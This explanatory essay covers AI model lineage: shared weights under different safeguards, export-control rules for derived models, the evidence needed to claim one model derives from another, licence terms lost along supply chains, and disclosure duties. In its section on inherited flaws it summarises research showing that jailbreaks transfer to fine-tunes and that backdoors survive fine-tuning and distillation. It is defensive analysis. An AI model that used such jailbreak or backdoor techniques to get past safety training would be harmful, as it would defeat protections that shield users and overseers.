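Anthropic has set different limits on the same weights. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Its system card describes them as "two configurations" of one model (Anthropic, 2026). When separate AI systems called classifiers flag a request to Fable as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards.

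The stored weights need the stricter of the two products' labels, because a thief who copied them would not get the classifiers and would have something closer to Mythos than to Fable.

The substitution also makes it harder to track which model produced synthetic data. A dataset that a customer labels "written by Fable 5" may include some answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the substitution happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and that it tells users each time, so a customer can record which model wrote each answer.

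Anthropic says it filters distillation requests because the resulting models could spread near-frontier abilities without appropriate safeguards. This limit concerns capability and safeguards, since distillation doesn't involve taking the model's weights. The announcement doesn't mention checkpoints or any smaller models that Anthropic might distil for itself. Most readers wouldn't look for such rules in a product launch, so the omission is weak evidence about the company's internal practice.

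### The 2025 export rule

American export controls have treated derived models in more detail. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule* in 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. M, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴, would have fallen far below that threshold, so suppose the laboratory had trained a larger version with 2 × 10²⁶.

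| Made from the larger M | Treatment under the rule's entry for weights |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Covered, because later training adds to the original count |
| Quantized copy | Covered explicitly if foreign-produced; elsewhere, rounding doesn't lower the count |
| Checkpoint | No separate rule; on a literal count, covered once training reached 10²⁶ |
| Student | Covered if enough of its training used the larger M's unpublished answers |
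| Merge | Not mentioned |
| Dataset, embeddings or activations | Not covered, because they are not values learned in training |

If the laboratory saved 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, the first 99 would fall below the threshold. The hundredth would need a licence, although it would hardly differ from the 99th.

The provision on student models comes closest to Denning's rule. When more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the Bureau of Industry and Security required the exporter to add the operations that produced the data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add all the operations that had trained the teacher too.

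Training a student with seven billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²³ operations, which is under 1 per cent of the threshold. If 9 per cent of its training used the larger M's private answers, its count would stay at that figure. At 11 per cent, the exporter would add 2 × 10²⁶ operations, putting the student over the threshold. New York's amended law, by contrast, never counts a teacher's operations toward its student's.

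The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated some ways of avoiding this. Checkpoints and fine-tunes of one teacher counted as a single model, so a developer could not avoid the test by taking 6 per cent of the data from M and 6 per cent from F. But the test covered only unpublished data, so a student trained on answers that M's owner had published would not inherit M's count. The entry also did not control D itself, so the laboratory could have sent D abroad without a licence under this entry. A student trained on D there might still have needed a licence, because the rule covered foreign-made weights produced with certain advanced chips subject to US controls.

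The rule included a form of declassification by exempting published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, on the grounds that nobody would have a reason to steal them. Further training of a published model stayed exempt up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the benchmark operation count for the best published model, whichever was higher.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also set security rules for companies that wanted special authorization to build data centres abroad. They had to keep any controlled weights stored there on dedicated devices and limit how much data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to carry the weights out within six months, it had to be a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one for answering prompts. A 140-gigabyte file would take six months to leave at about 8.9 kilobytes a second,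 or some 2,200 tokens of text a second. The 4-bit copy would take as long at 2.2 kilobytes a second. The same connection could therefore carry out the compressed model in a quarter of the time, which is another reason for the lineage log to record quantized copies.

These provisions were little tested in practice. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule, and it stopped enforcing it. By the middle of 2026 it had still not formally removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) that the bureau had not specifically addressed what would happen to the controls on weights.

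### The letter about Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by name, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a letter from the department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said its other models were unaffected.

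Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the licence requirement as applying to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Neither that essay nor Mayer Brown's analysis mentions a clause on checkpoints, fine-tunes or distilled models. If the letter had no such clause, it did not make clear whether a fine-tune of Fable sold under another name would have needed a licence.

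The answer depends on what the letter controlled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out three possibilities: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, or any access to the running model. A control on weights would naturally extend to fine-tunes and quantized copies but not to student models. A control on dangerous content could reach D if D's text included such content. A control on access to two named products would extend to nothing else.

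Distillation also matters to this dispute. Commerce had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. Harvard Law Review suggests that the department might reply that giving users access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they could distil it. The essay finds this unconvincing, since export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as a release of its source code, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct that code from the program. The argument also works only if the controlled item is M's capability, because a student contains none of its teacher's weights. The department would then have to explain why it did not restrict similar models. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the ability that prompted the order. In a letter published by Representative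 Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House asked the department whether this was true.

On 26 June the department partly lifted the restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organizations. Mayer Brown adds that the letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. Since the two products share the same weights, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could apparently work on those weights as Mythos 5 without a licence, but would still need one to work on them as Fable 5. A label attached to the hash of the weights, with separate limits for each configuration, would have avoided this contradiction.

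The contradiction lasted four days. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, says that the department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after negotiating with Anthropic out of public view. The House members had asked what criteria it would use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, but didn't say what had changed since 12 June. Another developer under a similar order could not tell from that statement what evidence would get the order lifted.

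## Holding someone to account on lineage evidence

Suppose the laboratory that owns M finds a public model that looks like a copy of the fine-tune F. How sure the laboratory needs to be depends on what it plans to do next. People use lineage evidence to enforce licences, warn users about inherited flaws, decide who has legal duties and accuse rivals, and a mistake has different consequences in each case.

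| Use | Cost of a false link | Cost of a missed link |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a licence | An innocent developer has to answer a claim | A developer keeps ignoring the terms |
| Warning about an inherited flaw | Someone runs an unnecessary test | A vulnerable model stays in use |
| Assigning legal duties | A company does needless work or loses a contract | Nobody answers for the model |
| Accusing a rival | An innocent company loses its reputation and perhaps its customers | The rival profits from copying |

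One way to set the standard of proof is to compare the two costs. If p is the probability that the link is real, acting on it is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false link / (cost of a false link + cost of a missed link)

Let p be the probability that one model was derived from another. If an unnecessary test costs $2,000 and a missed flaw costs $198,000, a security team should send a warning whenever p is above 1 per cent. If a wrongful accusation does nine times as much harm as letting a copy go unpunished, the accuser should wait until p is above 90 per cent. The threshold for a licence claim falls in between. An American civil court usually requires a claim to be more likely true than not, but a licensor needs much less evidence to send a polite inquiry.

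### Screening a thousand models

Suppose the laboratory screens 1,000 public models, two of which derive from M. Its test detects 95 per cent of true derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated models. On average, it produces

2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct flags

998 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false flags

About two of the twelve flags are right, so each has a 16 per cent chance of being right. That chance is high enough to justify a security warning for each flag, but far too low to justify an accusation.

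The test is accurate, but there are 499 unrelated models for every derivative, so its 1 per cent false-positive rate produces more false flags than true ones. A flag multiplies the odds of a link by 95 (0.95/0.01), raising them from 1:499 to about 1:5. If the laboratory already had evidence, such as a tip from a former employee, that made a link to a particular model as likely as not, the same flag would raise the probability to 99 per cent.

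Published accuracy figures can therefore mislead. Help Net Security reported that 98.1 per cent of the matches made by Cisco's Model Provenance Kit were right, but about half the pairs in the benchmark were related. The figure implies one false match among the 56 unrelated pairs, an error rate of 1.8 per cent, although another breakdown of the benchmark shows none. At that rate, screening the same 1,000 models would produce about 18 false matches, and only one match in ten would be right. The rate for ordinary models may well be lower, because Cisco filled the benchmark with difficult cases, but 56 pairs are too few to establish that.

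A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate and the laboratory runs it on the twelve flagged models, it will flag, on average, 1.8 of the 1.9 true derivatives and only 0.1 of the ten unrelated models. A model flagged by both tests therefore has a 95 per cent chance of deriving from M. However, the two tests together find only 90 per cent of derivatives.

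If the second test instead repeats half of the first one's mistakes, five unrelated models remain and the chance is only 27 per cent. Fingerprints taken from the same weights may share mistakes in this way. All five signals in Cisco's kit come from one set of weights, so two models trained from the same random seed could match on several at once. A behavioural test is a better second check, though it isn't fully independent, because a model's weights determine its behaviour. The best second check is evidence from outside the model, such as a training log or an invoice.

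### Two accusations in South Korea

A dispute in January 2026 showed how badly a similarity score can mislead. Upstage, a South Korean company, was competing in a government programme for models trained from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the chief executive of a rival firm, Sionic AI, alleged on 1 January that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. The evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity in some of the LayerNorm parameters, which are short lists of numbers that rescale data between layers.

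These numbers are mostly positive and close together, so almost any two lists have a high cosine similarity. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have opposite patterns but score 0.99. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives the correct answer, −1. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later made this correction and added two comparisons:

| Models | Relationship | Original score | Corrected score |
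|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi (from Microsoft) and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Fine-tune and parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The original test would have flagged nearly any pair of models, so running it on more layers would have repeated the mistake. The corrected scores removed the evidence against Upstage but didn't prove its innocence, because they covered only LayerNorm parameters, which make up less than 0.0002 per cent of the model.

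Upstage's own records were more useful. On 2 January it presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 officials and industry representatives, while some 2,000 people watched online, according to Digital Today. The dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification, Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*. In the Pangu dispute, outsiders never saw such records, and the model's origin remains unclear.

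Another accusation in the same programme was correct. An analysis found a 99.51 per cent similarity between the vision encoder (the part that processes images) in a Naver Cloud model and the one in Alibaba's Qwen. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder. The two accusations rested on similar percentages, but this one was stronger evidence because most encoder weights average close to zero, so unrelated encoders should score near zero. A similarity score is weak evidence unless the accuser also shows what unrelated models score on the same test.

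### Cisco's standard of proof

Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution accepts three kinds of evidence that one model derives from another:

- official documentation in which the model's publisher names the parent and the method;
- verification of the checkpoints, by matching hashes, comparing layers or repeating the derivation with a published script;
- authoritative analysis by a third party, either peer-reviewed or widely cited.

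Similar names and architectures are not enough to show that one model derives from another. Chang and colleagues add that statistical similarity between weights isn't enough on its own either. A high score from Cisco's kit is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of a link by Cisco's own standard. The boundary between the two is blurry, because comparing two checkpoints layer by layer also produces similarity scores.

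The standard works best when the publisher is honest. A company that hides its model's parent won't publish the documentation, and if it keeps the weights private, nobody outside can verify the checkpoints. That leaves only third-party analysis. "Widely cited" is a poor test of such analysis because a dramatic accusation can spread before anyone has checked it. It would be better to require analysts to publish their method and its error rate on unrelated models.

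Cisco classifies models as "independent" in unclear cases, preferring to miss a link than to report a false one. That default is reasonable for accusations and for licence claims that could end in court. The case for assuming a link instead is strongest when a parent model has a dangerous flaw.

### Warning people about inherited flaws

Fine-tuned models can inherit their parents' weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. The researchers developed jailbreaks on public models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each model, trained for general instructions, maths or programming. The jailbreaks worked significantly better on fine-tunes of the model used to develop them than on fine-tunes of other models.

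An attacker who knows the parent of a private model can prepare an attack without using the private model. Tan and colleagues made the fine-tunes themselves, from models with 7 to 13 billion weights, so the effect may be weaker in large commercial products. They also describe a defence that reduces the transfer without making the fine-tuned model less useful.

*Backdoors*, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, can also persist in derived models. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted backdoors survived fine-tuning and, in one case, passed from a teacher to its student through distillation. Knowing a model's parent also helps defenders detect backdoors. Ogawa and colleagues cite a detection method that relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them.

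A later audit may catch a missed link between models soon enough when the issue is an unpaid licence fee, but attackers can exploit a known flaw within days. Cisco says that after a security incident, an organisation needs lineage information to work out which of its other models are affected. An organisation that treats models as independent by default would miss some of them.

Chang and colleagues point out that a link to M doesn't prove that a model inherited the flaw. The laboratory should therefore tell users that their model may derive from M, explain how strong the evidence is and give them a way to test for the flaw. A false warning then does little harm, although users who receive too many warnings may start ignoring them.

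A shared registry could serve both purposes by recording unclear links as "unresolved", along with the test's score and error rates. A security team could then treat an unresolved link as real until someone had tested the model, while a licensor could treat it as unproven.

### Licence terms that disappear

Enforcing a licence requires a path from one artifact to the next and a record of the terms that apply at each step. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that used the model. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one artifact had no declared licence.

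For the remaining chains, they checked whether the dataset's type of licence also appeared on the application. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use if the user keeps the required notices, did so in 95.1 per cent of cases. Every type with stronger conditions did so in under 7 per cent. Share-alike licences, which require derivative works to keep the same terms, did so in 4.7 per cent.

Licences written specifically for AI models often forbid uses such as surveillance. Only 4.2 per cent of these licences carried over from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this kind, but of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 declared a different kind.

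The safer conclusion from these figures is that someone who reads only an application's licence will usually not learn about restrictions further up the chain. The figures don't show that 95 per cent of developers broke the law. An application's licence usually covers its own code, so a developer can put a permissive licence on the code and still obey the model's terms. Lawyers also dispute whether a model trained on a share-alike dataset has to carry the dataset's licence. The study covers only the small minority of models that declare their training data.

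Licences also tend to change within families of fine-tuned models, moving from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same licence. A fine-tuner can't normally remove the parent's conditions by choosing a new licence, so M's owner could still have a claim against someone who bought a descendant of F in good faith.

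Even permissive licence terms are often omitted. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 95.8 per cent of models with a permissive label didn't include the licence's full text. Among applications using models that included both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice.

A licence label can also be wrong from the start. Jewitt and colleagues describe Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under the permissive MIT licence, although the authors had never granted those rights. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A lineage record that contained only the MIT label would have omitted where the copies came from, which mattered most in court.

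Software could catch some of these problems. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, built a prototype that checks nearly 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications. It still depends on accurate links, so it can't detect a conflict with a parent model that the developer has hidden.

### Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released its Composer 2 model without saying that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. A developer known as Fynn found out within hours, as VentureBeat reported. Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through another program and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl".

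Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, soon confirmed the link. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss".

Outsiders couldn't compare the weights because Cursor hadn't published them. The identifier alone would not have met Cisco's standard, since it is only a name. It was still strong evidence, because Cursor's own system had sent it and Cursor had no obvious reason to invent a connection with Kimi. The discovery also depended on luck. Fynn said the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor quickly blocked it again.

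The undisclosed use of Kimi K2.5 in Composer 2 didn't mean that Cursor had stolen anything. Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through "an authorized commercial partnership" with the hosting company Fireworks AI. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may still not have met the licence's requirement to credit Kimi. Customers also had a reason to want to know which model Composer 2 was built on, because a flaw found in Kimi K2.5 might also affect Composer 2.

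### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) explains that the duty began on 2 August 2025, but that providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's template (2025) has a "Model dependencies" field. If a model is a modification of another general-purpose model already on the EU market, the provider must name that model there and link to its summary where one is available. According to Mondaq, a company that significantly modifies a model has to describe only the training content it used for the modification. Readers have to follow the link to learn about the rest of the training content.

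If a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Kimi's original training, far above the one-third threshold for becoming a provider. If Cursor offered Composer 2 in the EU as a general-purpose model, and Kimi K2.5 was already on the market there, the published summary should have named Kimi.

The field doesn't have to include a parent that was never on the EU market. The outside company that trained X on M's answers wouldn't have to list M there either, because X isn't a modified version of M. The template does cover synthetic data separately.

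Readers also can't check what a provider writes. The Swiss National AI Institute's (2026) summary for Apertus 1.5 lists "N/A" for model dependencies. There is no reason to doubt this, but a dishonest developer could write the same thing. The entry is still useful because a specific public statement is easier to hold against a company later than silence.

If a company publishes the parent model's name, attackers learn which model to use when they prepare jailbreaks. The company could instead tell only its customers and regulators. But secrecy is weak protection when one developer can identify the parent in an afternoon, and it keeps users from learning that a newly discovered flaw may affect them.

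In the EU, regulators can also obtain evidence confidentially. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, says which information providers should give to companies that build on their models and which they should give to regulators on request. A regulator must state its legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for items on the form. The version of the form published by Dastra includes evidence of a model's provenance under "Model authenticity". If a provider supplied only a hash for that item, the regulator could identify the file but would learn nothing about the models it was derived from.

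### Who should have to prove the link

The accuser usually has to prove the claim. Otherwise a company could force a competitor to reveal valuable training methods just by accusing it of copying a model. A developer would also struggle to prove that it never used the model, because complete records of what it did use might run to trillions of tokens.

However, the developer is usually the only party with the evidence. M's owner can't examine a closed model's training logs, even with good reasons for suspicion. If the accuser had to prove everything from outside, companies could escape responsibility by keeping poor records and not releasing their weights.

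South Korea's government AI programme put the burden of proof on developers. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), Naver had used open-source encoders without licensing problems but failed a requirement to train with newly initialized weights. The Asia Business Daily reported that Naver would have advanced on its scores alone, and that the government expected companies to show they had reset and retrained any open-source weights. That demand was reasonable because the companies had chosen to compete for public support and had the necessary records. The same rule would be harsh on a volunteer who uploads a small fine-tune and has kept no logs.

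For most disputes, a shifting burden would be fairer. The accuser would first have to present specific evidence, including the test's error rate and how many models the accuser had screened before finding a match. If that evidence was strong enough, the developer would have to show its records to an independent examiner. If a large developer had a duty to keep records and couldn't produce them, the examiner should count that against it.

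The examiner could use each source of evidence to check the others:

| Method | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | The parent the developer names | The developer leaves it out |
| Inspection of training records | How training began and what data it used | The records are missing or false |
| Outside testing | Similarities in weights or behaviour | The test is wrong, or the weights are private |

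Inspection can resolve more disputes than the other two methods, provided the examiner reads the logs and also repeats some of the training between early checkpoints. For a suspected fine-tune of M, the first checkpoint matters most, because it should contain random numbers if the developer started from scratch.

That check would not help with X, because a student model can also start from random weights. Once M's owner presented M's usage logs, the examiner could search X's training data for the answers recorded in them.
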